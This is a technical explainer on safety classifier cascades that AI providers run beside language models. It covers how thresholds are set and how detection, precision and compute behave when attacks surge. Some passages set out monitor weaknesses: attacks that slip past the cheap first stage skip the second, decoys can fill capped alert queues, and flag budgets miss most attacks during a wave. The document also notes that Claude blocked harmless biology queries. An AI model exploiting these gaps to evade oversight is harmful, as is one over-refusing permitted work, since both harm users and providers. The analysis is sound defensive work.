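# Safety cascades when the share of adversarial traffic suddenly rises

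## What a safety cascade is and how its thresholds are set

A safety cascade is a chain of classifiers that an AI provider runs alongside a language model to catch harmful requests. The first stage uses little compute and checks all traffic. It sends suspicious cases to a second stage, which uses more compute, is more accurate, and decides whether to block them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all described such systems, mostly aimed at requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks.

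The main reason to use a cascade is to reduce compute costs. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (February 2025) presented a defence without a cascade, in which separately trained classifiers screened the traffic of the company's Claude models. The defence worked well against attackers, but Anthropic later reported that it raised compute costs by 23.7% and refused an additional 0.38% of harmless queries. Nearly all of that extra compute went on requests that a check using far less compute could have approved.

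A cascade saves this money only while most traffic is harmless. Its operators set thresholds and buy capacity for ordinary days, when attacks are rare. An attack wave, meaning a sudden rise in the number of adversarial requests from any cause, changes the traffic but not the settings. The consequences depend on what those settings do and what traffic the operators were seeing when they chose them.

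### One request through two stages

Suppose a user asks how to grow a certain bacterium. The first stage gives the request a score, which is higher the more the request resembles the harmful examples in the classifier's training data. The provider has already set a threshold, the score above which a stage escalates or blocks a request. If the bacterium question scores below it, the language model answers without further checks. If it scores above, the second stage scores the request too, and the user sees a refusal only if that score also exceeds a threshold. A false alarm in the first stage therefore uses some compute and may briefly delay the answer, so the provider can set the first threshold low.

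The detection rate is the share of harmful requests that a stage, or the whole cascade, catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model with a built-in request screen, reports results on WildJailbreak, a test set of 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts, all written in the style of attacks. With the threshold at 0.3, the fast classifier caught 88.9% of the harmful prompts and flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones. At 0.2, the same classifier caught 95.5% and flagged 16.2%.

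Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful. In the example, a threshold of 0.3 flags about 1,778 harmful prompts and 14 harmless ones, which is a precision of 99%. It is this high mostly because nine out of ten prompts in the test set are harmful. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the same detection and false-positive rates would give a precision of about 1.3%. In every 1,000 requests, the classifier would flag about 67 harmless ones and, on average, slightly less than one harmful one. (The false-positive rate on real traffic would be far lower, because ordinary questions look much less like attacks than WildJailbreak's harmless prompts do.) The two cases differ in their base rate, the share of all requests that are adversarial or harmful. The base rate is a property of the traffic, so testing a classifier can't determine it.

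The simple design blocks a harmful request only if it crosses both thresholds. The cascade's detection rate is therefore the first stage's detection rate multiplied by the share of escalated harmful requests that the second stage catches. Two stages that each catch 95% of the harmful requests that reach them catch about 90% together, and improving the second stage can't recover what the first one missed. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker who can get past the weak model never has to get past the strong one.

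The same study also found settings at which a cascade did slightly better than its more compute-intensive second stage alone, probably because the two classifiers make different mistakes and the first clears many requests that the second would have wrongly flagged. The researchers note that this gain may not hold against an attacker who targets the first stage.

### Anthropic's production system

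*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the most fully documented cascade, built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The cascade's first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, which are the internal numbers the model produces as it processes text. Because the model produces these numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. According to the paper, a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

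The probe scores every exchange while the model is writing its answer. When the score crosses the threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. This classifier examines the user's request and the model's answer together. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

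A high probe score can thus push a borderline case over the blocking threshold, and a very low classifier score can cancel an alarm from the probe. Including the probe's score in the sum helps because the probe's errors overlap less with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' errors overlap with each other.

On live traffic between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, the escalation rate, the share of all traffic that the first stage sends to the second, was about 5.5%. The system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, so it judged more than 99% of the escalated exchanges acceptable.

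Cunningham and colleagues compare this system with three predecessors: their own version of the 2025 design, a single "exchange classifier" that examines request and answer together for all traffic, and an earlier cascade. The first stage of that cascade was a language model about a third the size of the second, and it escalated about 10% of traffic.

| System | Compute, relative to the 2025 design | Refusals on production traffic | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries |
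|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier on all traffic | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Earlier cascade, about 10% escalated | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe cascade, about 5.5% escalated | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

Red-teamers are people a company pays to attack its system. A serious vulnerability here is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The counts in the last column are very small (one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the probe cascade), so the ranking of the lower three rows is uncertain.

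The paper's headline comparison is between a refusal rate of 0.05% and the 0.38% from 2025, but the team's own version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073%, and the earlier cascade refused less than the new one. Refusals were already low, so the benefit of the probe was that it saved compute.

The design has since moved to newer models and other domains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes the same two steps for cybersecurity. A probe screens all traffic and escalates whatever it flags as cyber-related to a trained language model, whose verdict is combined with the probe's to decide whether to block. On most interfaces, a less capable Claude model now answers blocked requests instead of the user receiving a refusal.

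### Other designs: a middle band and a topic filter

In Anthropic's cascade, a high probe score leads to a second look. For Gemini, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead gave the probe two thresholds (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). A request that scores at or below the lower threshold passes, and one that scores at or above the upper threshold counts as an attack without further review. Only requests that score in between go to a prompted language model, whose verdict is final. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had suggested such a three-way split (harmless, harmful, unsure) the year before.

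The Gemini study concerns requests for help with cyberattacks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower error on the test data than Flash alone, at roughly one fiftieth of the inference cost. At a setting that sent about 8% of cases to Flash, the error was lower than that of either the probe or Flash alone. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so it is safer to conclude that the cascade is about as good as Flash and much cheaper. *CT0*, whose cascade also escalates a middle band, reports a similar result. Its cascade caught 94.4% of harmful prompts, against 96.6% for its slow judge alone, with a similar false-positive rate, and ran the judge on a third of the requests.

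The 8% is a share of test examples, many of them attacks, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's 5.5%, which is a share of live traffic. Google has put misuse probes into production based on this research, but the published cascade results come from test sets.

The upper threshold keeps obvious attacks from using second-stage capacity, which matters when that capacity runs short. But any harmless request that scores very high on the probe is also flagged, with no chance of correction.

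OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a different first stage, a fast classifier that determines only whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. Anything on those topics goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to place the response in a taxonomy of threats and block the high-risk categories. For some higher-risk uses, classifiers on the model's activations can also pause the answer mid-stream while a separate check runs.

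A topic filter sends a student's homework question about viruses to the second stage along with an attempt to make a weapon. The escalation rate can therefore rise when the subject becomes more popular, even if there are no attackers. Cunningham and colleagues draw the same contrast with their own probe, which they trained to detect jailbreak attempts (prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards).

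OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the version of this monitor used with the previous models had end-to-end detection rates of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. OpenAI built that evaluation from borderline, investigated and synthetic cases, so the rates on everyday misuse could well be higher. The results table lists only detection rates, and readers can infer little about where the thresholds are set without the corresponding false-positive rates.

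### How providers choose the thresholds

Reference traffic is the sample of requests a provider uses to set its thresholds. Anthropic used different samples for different stages. For the second stage of the earlier cascade, Cunningham and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of a million real ChatGPT conversations, and set the threshold so that the classifier, running on its own, flagged 0.1% of them. For the first stage, they set the threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming. The 10% escalation rate was a result of this threshold rather than a target, because that share of ordinary traffic scores as high on a weak classifier as red-team attacks do.

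Thresholds that work well on a public dataset may not work well in production, so the team ran the probe cascade for a month as a shadow deployment. The classifiers scored real traffic and the provider recorded their verdicts, but the verdicts had no effect on users. The figures of 5.5% and 0.05% come from this month and describe one model's traffic during one December, including the holidays.

Kramár and colleagues chose their probe thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of errors. A false positive on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false positive on a harmless question that resembles an attack 2. The data on which they tuned the threshold contained only ordinary prompts and short attacks, so the rule came down to minimising

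50 × false-positive rate + 5 × miss rate

where the miss rate is one minus the detection rate. Under this rule, one extra percentage point of false alarms is as bad as ten extra points of missed attacks.

Any such number reflects a decision about how much annoyance to accept. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, a zone it calls a "safety margin", and can widen that zone to miss fewer harmful ones. It did so for Claude Fable 5, which it launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes an early company figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to a weaker model, so as many as one in 20 could have involved one. Sessions are longer than exchanges, and the block covered a much wider range of requests, but this is still a very different operating point from 0.05%.

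Anthropic took weeks to move the classifier's boundary back. In August, its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a cut of about 85% in biology-related switches. To achieve this, the company rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Changing a threshold can take a minute, but on its own it reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

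### Where the rarity of attacks comes in

All of these procedures assume that attacks are rare, sometimes openly and sometimes only in their wording. Cunningham and colleagues variously call their 0.1% on WildChat a "refusal rate", a "flag rate" and a "false positive rate". These terms are interchangeable only if practically nothing in the sample is harmful. If 1% of the conversations in a sample were attacks, a threshold that flagged the top 0.1% could have a false-positive rate near zero and still miss at least nine in ten attacks.

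In the Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues give misses a weight of 5 and false alarms a weight of 50, and they justify the heavier penalty on false alarms partly by the rarity of real attacks. The expected harm from misses is the share of requests that are attacks, times the miss rate, times the harm of one miss. The expected harm from false alarms is calculated the same way, using the share of requests that are harmless. A ratio of 5 to 50 fits, for instance, a provider who considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm and expects about one attack in 1,000 requests. If attacks became ten times as common, that provider should weight the two errors about equally, but the weights in the formula would stay at 5 and 50 unless someone changed them.

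Cunningham, Peng and colleagues make the assumption explicit in their formula for the cost of a cascade:

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

Here f is the fraction of *harmless* requests that the first stage passes to the second. The researchers leave out harmful requests because they assume these make up a negligible fraction of production traffic. A complete count would also include the harmful requests that the first stage escalates, whose share of traffic is the base rate times the first stage's detection rate. At a base rate of one in 10,000, this adds at most 0.01 percentage points to an escalation rate of 5.5%, so the omission makes almost no difference on an ordinary day.

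The formula also reproduces the figures that Anthropic published a year later, with f now standing for the share of all traffic that is escalated. Suppose the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange. In the earlier cascade, the first stage used about a third of a unit and escalated 10% of traffic, for a total of 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, which matches the paper. In the newer system, the probe uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, for a total of 0.055 units. This is about an eighth of the earlier total, which matches the eightfold reduction reported in the paper.

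Because the newer cascade's first stage uses very little compute, its total compute depends almost entirely on the escalation rate, f. Doubling f would double the compute the newer cascade uses, whereas it would have raised the earlier cascade's by 23%.

Few figures have been published on how rare attacks are, and the nearest ones measure how often models produce bad outputs, which is slightly different. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the results automatically. It forecast that, in every 100,000 conversation turns, about 8.6 would violate its harassment policy, about 70 would contain disallowed sexual content, and about 20 would contain disallowed mental-health responses. These rates leave out attacks that the model refuses and include bad answers to innocent questions. The sample also covers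 only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, a setting that a careful attacker would presumably switch off.

Anthropic's refusal figure of 0.05% gives a rough ceiling on the base rate of harmful exchanges in its own domain. The cascade cannot have caught more harmful exchanges than it flagged, so the base rate is at most 0.05% divided by the detection rate. If the cascade caught 90% of harmful exchanges, fewer than 6 in 10,000 exchanges were harmful. If it caught half, at most 1 in 1,000 were. Nobody outside the company knows the detection rate on real attacks. Some of the flagged exchanges were surely harmless, so the true base rate would be below the ceiling.

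## What a higher base rate does to each stage

In the simplest kind of attack wave, people send many more harmful requests of the same kinds as before, while harmless traffic stays the same. Statisticians call this a prior shift, or label shift. The base rate changes, but harmful and harmless requests each look the way they did when the provider set its thresholds. Real waves are rarely this simple. A jailbreak that spreads, for example, also tends to lower the detection rate. But the simple case can be worked out with arithmetic alone, and it gives a baseline for the more complicated ones.

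### Which quantities move

Suppose that H harmless and A harmful requests arrive in an hour. Four rates describe the cascade:

- e is the share of harmless requests that the first stage escalates.
- b is the share of harmless requests that the whole cascade blocks.
- d₁ is the share of harmful requests that the first stage escalates.
- d₂ is the share of escalated harmful requests that the second stage blocks.

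The hourly totals follow directly:

escalations = e × H + d₁ × A

correct blocks = d₁ × d₂ × A

misses = (1 − d₁ × d₂) × A

false blocks = b × H

precision = correct blocks ÷ (correct blocks + false blocks)

Each of the four rates is a share of harmless requests alone or of harmful requests alone, so none of them depends on the mix. The first stage catches the same share of attacks whether ten arrive or ten thousand. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek et al., 2020) shows that, for any classifier, a change in the base rate alone changes the precision but not the detection or false-positive rates.

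It helps to write precision in terms of the ratio of harmful to harmless cases, as Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, does. For a cascade, this gives

correct blocks ÷ false blocks = (A ÷ H) × (d₁ × d₂ ÷ b)

The first bracket describes the traffic and the second the classifiers. If attacks become 100 times as common, the ratio of correct blocks to false ones also rises 100-fold, even though the classifiers haven't improved.

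### A worked example

A hypothetical provider receives 1,000,000 harmless requests every hour. The first stage escalates 5.5% of the harmless requests and 95% of the harmful ones. The second stage catches 95% of the harmful requests that reach it, and the cascade blocks 0.05% of all harmless requests.

The 5.5% and the 0.05% are shares of all traffic in the production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe. The other numbers are hypothetical. The 5.5% should be very close to the rate among harmless requests, but the 0.05% probably somewhat overstates the rate of false blocks, because some of those refusals were surely correct.

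| Attacks per hour | Base rate | Escalations | Correct blocks | Misses | False blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 55,095 | 90 | 10 | 500 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 64,500 | 9,025 | 975 | 500 | 95% |
| 50,000 | 4.8% | 102,500 | 45,125 | 4,875 | 500 | 99% |
| 250,000 | 20% | 292,500 | 225,625 | 24,375 | 500 | 99.8% |

Between the top row and the bottom row, total traffic grows by 25% and escalations grow more than fivefold. The first stage escalates 95 of every 100 attacks but only 5.5 of every 100 harmless requests, so one extra attack gives the second stage as much work as 17 extra harmless requests. About 58,000 attacks an hour, less than 6% of all traffic, are enough to double its load. In the bottom row, the harmful requests that the cost formula from Cunningham, Peng and colleagues leaves out make up 237,500 of the 292,500 escalations. (The table assumes that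 the second stage can keep up. If it can't, queues and delays add to the trouble.)

Missed attacks rise from about 10 an hour to more than 24,000, in proportion to total attacks. At any base rate, the cascade lets through roughly one attack for every nine it blocks. Slightly more than half of the missed attacks never reach the second stage.

Precision improves as attacks increase. In the quiet hour, about 85% of the blocked requests are harmless. Correct and false blocks are equal in number at about 554 attacks an hour, and at 10,000 attacks only one block in 20 is a mistake. The cascade still wrongly blocks 500 harmless requests an hour, but they are a much smaller share of all blocks.

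Ratios alone are a poor choice for a monitoring dashboard. Precision is highest in the hour when the most attacks get through, and the percentage of attacks caught stays at 90% throughout. A team that watched only those two numbers would think the cascade was performing better than ever, even though misses were at 2,500 times their usual level. The dashboard also needs counts, especially of escalations and blocks.

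### The base-rate fallacy

The 15% in the top row surprises most people because the cascade catches 90% of attacks and wrongly blocks only one harmless request in 2,000. This is the base-rate fallacy: judging how likely an alarm is to be correct from the detector's error rates alone, ignoring how rare the event is.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), the classic paper on base rates in computer security, starts with the example of a medical test. The test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 who are sick test positive, but so do 9,999 of the healthy ones. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

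Axelsson then imagines a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an attack. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson concludes that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks. Several systems the paper reviews had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high.

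Erbacher's 2022 review from the US Army Research Laboratory, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, finds that the cybersecurity field still lacks a clear idea of how low a false-alarm rate has to be.

Low precision matters less for an automatic cascade than for the systems Axelsson had in mind, where a security officer has to investigate the alarms. Axelsson expected the officer to lose faith in the system once half of its alarms were false. A cascade blocks requests without anyone reading them. Refusing 500 harmless requests in a million may be acceptable in order to stop 90 requests for help with weapons, even though the precision is only 15%. The same precision would be a serious problem if the provider banned accounts after a single flag or paid people to read every flagged conversation.

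A rise in intrusions would affect Axelsson's calculation at a base rate far below the "say 30% or more" that Axelsson thinks necessary. Axelsson is right that an installation with that many intrusions would have a serious problem anyway. If ten log records count as one event, as Axelsson assumes, the detector with a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 raises 100 false alarms on 100,000 events a day. If intrusions rose from two a day to 100, or 0.1% of events, half of the alarms would be real. In the running example, precision reaches 95% at a base rate of 1%.

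The paper also expresses little concern about events that raise no alarm, because when attacks are very rare, almost everything that passes a detector is harmless, however bad the detector is. This is less true during an attack wave. In the running example's quiet hour, about one in 100,000 of the requests that the cascade lets through is harmful. With 250,000 attacks, it is one in 42.

### Why balanced benchmarks reveal little about precision

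Many researchers test safety classifiers on roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts. Harmful examples are hard to collect, so researchers tend to keep all of them and only some of the harmless ones. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) warns that precision measured on such a test set is too optimistic. The 99% precision on WildJailbreak is an example.

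*Improving LLM Reliability through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection* (Sharma, Tapas and Patra, 2026) shows how large the gap can be. The paper presents a four-level cascade that decides when a language model should decline to answer. One of its test sets, intended to "simulate real-world deployment traffic", is a balanced mix of 1,000 safe, unsafe and adversarial prompts. Traffic with that mix would be a worse attack wave than the one in the bottom row of the table.

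In its strict mode, the system caught every unsafe prompt with a precision of 50%. If half of the test prompts were unsafe, it must also have flagged every safe one, which is the same result as blocking everything. In its adaptive mode, which adjusts thresholds to the subject and the user, it caught 98% of unsafe prompts with a precision of 95%. On a balanced test set, those figures imply a false-positive rate of about 5.2%. At that rate, the quiet hour in the running example would produce about 51,600 false blocks and 98 correct ones, a precision of 0.2%. Precision would reach the reported 95% only if attacks rose to about a million an hour, as many as the safe prompts.

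The implied 5.2% assumes a balanced set, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on that assumption. Sharma and colleagues also report false-positive rates by subject, and even the lowest, 2% for medical questions, would raise precision in the quiet hour to only about 0.5%.

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of systems that detect when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. In the test sets that also included normal cases, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share. They also tested their own detectors, one of which caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of the other sessions. On its nearly balanced test set, that works out to a precision of about 80%, meaning that about 80% of the sessions it flagged were attacks. Precision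 falls to 7.6% when attacks make up 2% of sessions, and to 0.4% when they make up 0.1%.

Precision also depended on the kind of harmless session. At the same 2% attack rate, it was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them resembled attacks.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model broke the harassment policy on about 18% of a set of deliberately difficult prompts. On a sample meant to represent ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns might break it, a rate about 300 times lower.

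*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) recommends precision for evaluating detectors of rare events, but adds that it misleads when the test set contains too many attacks. Brabec and colleagues advise measuring the detection rate and the false-positive rate separately, each on a sample large enough to estimate it reliably, and then calculating precision for any base rate of interest. They argue against using a test set with a realistic mix, because it would contain too few attacks to measure the detection rate well.

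The false-positive rate is the hardest part of a cascade's performance to measure because it is so small. On a benchmark of 500 safe prompts, a system that wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests would get a perfect score more than three times out of four. But a perfect score is also compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 0.6%. At that rate, the system in the running example would make 6,000 false blocks an hour, and its precision in the quiet hour would be 1.5% instead of 15%.

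The safe prompts also have to resemble what users send. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set the thresholds of several jailbreak detectors so that each would flag 5% of the prompts in a curated set of instructions, then ran the detectors on prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged between 12% and 27% of the harmless ones, depending on which language model it was monitoring. If the running example's false-positive rate of 0.05% were too low by the same factor, precision in the quiet hour would be between 3% and 7%. With 250,000 attacks, precision would still be almost 99%, so a team that checked it only during an attack wave would not notice the error.

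## How different threshold rules react to an attack wave

The calculations so far assume that the provider leaves its thresholds alone during the wave. In practice, some thresholds move with the traffic, either automatically or because someone reruns a calibration script. Whether the cascade then becomes stricter or laxer depends on the rule behind the threshold. Four rules cover most systems:

- **Fixed score:** the provider picks a number and keeps it.
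- **Fixed false-positive rate:** the provider picks the score that flags, say, 1% of a sample of harmless reference traffic.
- **Flag budget:** the provider flags a fixed share of current traffic, such as the top 1% of scores over the past day.
- **Minimum expected cost:** the provider puts a cost on each miss and each false positive, estimates the base rate, and picks the score with the lowest expected total.

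These rules can produce very different results in the same attack wave. In a simple example, a single classifier's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones. On an ordinary day, 0.01% of requests are harmful. The provider flags 1% of traffic, which puts the threshold at 2.33 and catches 75% of harmful requests. An attack wave then raises the harmful share to 5%, and nothing else about the requests changes.

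### Thresholds that stay where they are

A fixed score threshold stays at 2.33 during an attack wave, and the detection rate stays at 75% and the false-positive rate at 1%. But in every million requests, the classifier flags about 47,000, up from 10,000, and misses about 12,600 harmful requests, up from 25.

With a fixed score threshold, the provider therefore cannot control the number of flags. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of security-alert triage, reports that a threshold fixed in advance kept most of the detection rate but let false positives exceed the intended ten a day, slightly on average and by more on some days. The study's recommended system opened about 113 case files a day at its frozen threshold, and only 6.6 of them contained no attack. Most of the workload came from attacks, so more attacks would have increased it.

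The second rule, a fixed false-positive rate, is common in research. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), a paper on a moderation model, compares classifiers by giving each the lowest threshold that flags no more than 5% of the safe items in a test set. At that limit, the paper's model catches 78.6% of harmful requests, while a competitor with almost the same F1 score (a single number that combines precision and detection rate) catches 46.6%. Unlike a fixed score, this rule makes thresholds comparable between classifiers whose scores mean different things.

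As long as the reference sample stays the same, this rule produces the same threshold, so it behaves exactly like a fixed score during a wave. But if a provider refreshes the sample from live traffic and treats everything in it as harmless, attacks enter the sample and the rule becomes a flag budget.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids this by setting its limit on harmless traffic alone. On an ordinary day the choice hardly matters. In the example, the two thresholds differ only in the third decimal place.

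### A flag budget moves the wrong way

Operators set a flag budget because reviewers can read only so many conversations and second-stage compute costs money. Harmful requests tend to score higher than harmless ones, so during a wave they take up more of the top 1%. To keep the flagged share at 1%, the threshold in the example has to rise from 2.33 to about 3.85, which lowers the detection rate from 75% to about 20%.

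A better classifier would not help. The harmful requests that a system flags cannot outnumber all the requests it flags, so

base rate × detection rate ≤ flag budget

and therefore

detection rate ≤ flag budget ÷ base rate

With a budget of 1%, even a perfect classifier catches only one attack in five at a base rate of 5%, and one in 20 at a base rate of 20%. Precision meanwhile rises from under 1% to more than 99%, so the few flags look reliable even though the classifier misses most attacks.

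The same bound applies to the running example. Suppose the provider held escalations at 5.5% of all traffic while 250,000 attacks an hour arrived alongside the million harmless requests. The first stage could then escalate 68,750 requests an hour, or at most 27.5% of the attacks, instead of 95%. The cascade would miss at least 184,000 attacks an hour, compared with about 24,000 under the unchanged threshold. A fixed budget of 55,000 escalations an hour would be even tighter because it doesn't grow with traffic, and it would cover at most 22% of the attacks.

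How quickly this happens depends on the window. If the provider sets the threshold from the past 24 hours of steady traffic, one hour into the wave the threshold has risen only to 2.39 and the classifier still catches 73% of attacks. After a full day, it catches 20%. When the wave ends, the threshold takes another day to come back down.

Another problem with a hard cap on alerts is that it favours whichever arrive first. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of intrusion-detection research, replayed a policy with a cap of ten alerts. On one dataset, earlier alerts filled the queue and the cap discarded both alerts that pointed to the real attack, even though four of the system's five detectors agreed on them. Raising the cap recovered them. The audit presents this as a counterexample, not a typical failure rate, and on another dataset the ten-alert cap preserved both attack campaigns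 while a cap of five lost both. Still, an attacker who knows about a cap has a reason to send decoys first.

*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulated fraud on Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, where a bank can briefly hold a suspicious transfer for an analyst to review. When fraud rose to five times its 2025 level while the alert budgets and the team of six analysts stayed the same, every rule tested stopped only 9% to 16% of the fraudulent value before the money moved, compared with 32% to 57% at the usual rate. The model that scored the transfers was no worse than before. Some of the drop came from analysts running out of time, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of the budgets. Still, the opposite change also fits the bound, since the share that one rule stopped rose from 59% to 64% when fraud fell to half its usual level.

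One of the simulated rules raised its threshold as the queue grew, but could not raise it above a score of 0.999. At five times the usual fraud, too many transfers scored higher than that, and 56% of the alerts expired before an analyst had dealt with them. Pramod and colleagues describe a similar limit in one monitor they built. It gave the maximum score to about a quarter of harmless transcripts, so no threshold could bring its false-positive rate down to 10%.

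A provider can still keep human review within a budget by blocking everything above a fixed score and giving its reviewers a random sample of the blocked requests. The damage comes from letting the reviewers' workload determine what the system blocks.

### The rule that minimises expected cost

Suppose a request has probability p of being harmful. If the provider flags it, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a false positive. If the provider lets it through, the expected cost is p times the cost of a miss. Flagging is cheaper when

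p ÷ (1 − p) > cost of a false positive ÷ cost of a miss

Bayes' rule splits the left-hand side into what the score reveals and what the provider knew beforehand:

p ÷ (1 − p) = likelihood ratio × base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)

The likelihood ratio measures how many times more common the request's score is among harmful requests than among harmless ones. Putting the two lines together gives the rule. Flag a request when

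likelihood ratio > (cost of a false positive ÷ cost of a miss) × (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate

As the base rate rises, the right-hand side falls, so the provider should flag requests on weaker evidence. A flag budget does the reverse.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the rule as a threshold on the probability. If correct decisions cost nothing, the provider should flag a request when p exceeds the cost of a false positive divided by the combined cost of a false positive and a miss. When a miss costs far more than a false positive, this threshold is very low. Elkan gives the example of a bank, which can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20, and refusing a fraudster is worth $20. Approving a payment earns the bank 2% of the amount if it is legitimate and loses the full amount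 if it is fraudulent. These figures imply that the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $10,000 payment when it exceeds about 2%.

Elkan's threshold does not depend on the base rate, because p already includes it. So a provider can leave the probability threshold alone and correct the probabilities instead. In log odds, meaning the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), the correction is a single addition:

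new log odds = old log odds + change in log prior odds

Here the prior odds are the base rate divided by one minus the base rate. Elkan proves an equivalent formula for probabilities. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives a version for any number of classes, which multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one, then rescales the results to sum to one.

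In the normal-score example, the rise from 0.01% to 5% adds 6.27 to every request's log odds of being harmful. A request with a score of 2 has a 0.045% chance of being harmful on the ordinary day and a 19% chance during the wave.

Saerens and colleagues tested the correction on artificial data. They trained a neural network on equal numbers of two classes, then applied it to data in which one class made up 10%. Accuracy was 90.1% without the correction and 94.0% with it, or 93.6% when they had to estimate the new class shares from unlabelled data. That shift changed the odds only ninefold, while the wave in the example changes them more than 500-fold.

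The correction depends on two assumptions, one of which is a pure prior shift. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) illustrates this with a disease outbreak in which more people fall ill but the symptoms stay the same.

The other assumption is that the classifier is calibrated, so that, for example, about 10% of the requests to which it assigns a 10% probability of harm are really harmful. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, note that modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated. They also found that a popular one-parameter fix left systematic errors, and that prior correction worked much better after they added a term to remove those errors.

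Poor calibration can do a lot of damage when the shift is large. Suppose the classifier in the example is overconfident, so that its log odds change twice as fast with the score as they should. Adding 6.27 to them then lowers the effective threshold only half as far as it should, to about 1.29, and the classifier misses 4.3% of attacks instead of 0.3%. Calibrating before the wave is better because there is time to collect labels. Sun, Song and Hero (2023) show in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* that adapting a calibrated classifier to a new base rate takes far fewer labelled examples than recalibrating it from scratch. By their estimates, making the error 100 times smaller takes about 100 times as many new examples when adapting and about 1,000 times as many when recalibrating from scratch.

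### What the cost rule does to the example

If 2.33 was the best threshold on the ordinary day, the provider must have considered a miss about 830 times as bad as a false positive. With the same weighting and a base rate of 5%, the best threshold drops to about 0.24. The table compares the rules during the wave.

| Rule | Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Misses per million requests | False positives per million requests |
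|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed score, or fixed false-positive rate on unchanged reference traffic | 2.33 | 75% | 1% | 12,600 | 9,400 |
| Flag budget of 1% | 3.85 | 20% | 0.006% | 40,100 | 57 |
| Minimum expected cost | 0.24 | 99.7% | 40% | 145 | 384,000 |

The cost rule treats each miss as equivalent to 830 false positives. By that weighting, its errors equal about 0.5 million false positives per million requests, compared with 10.4 million for the fixed score and 33 million for the flag budget. But the cost rule also refuses 40% of harmless requests, which most users would consider an outage.

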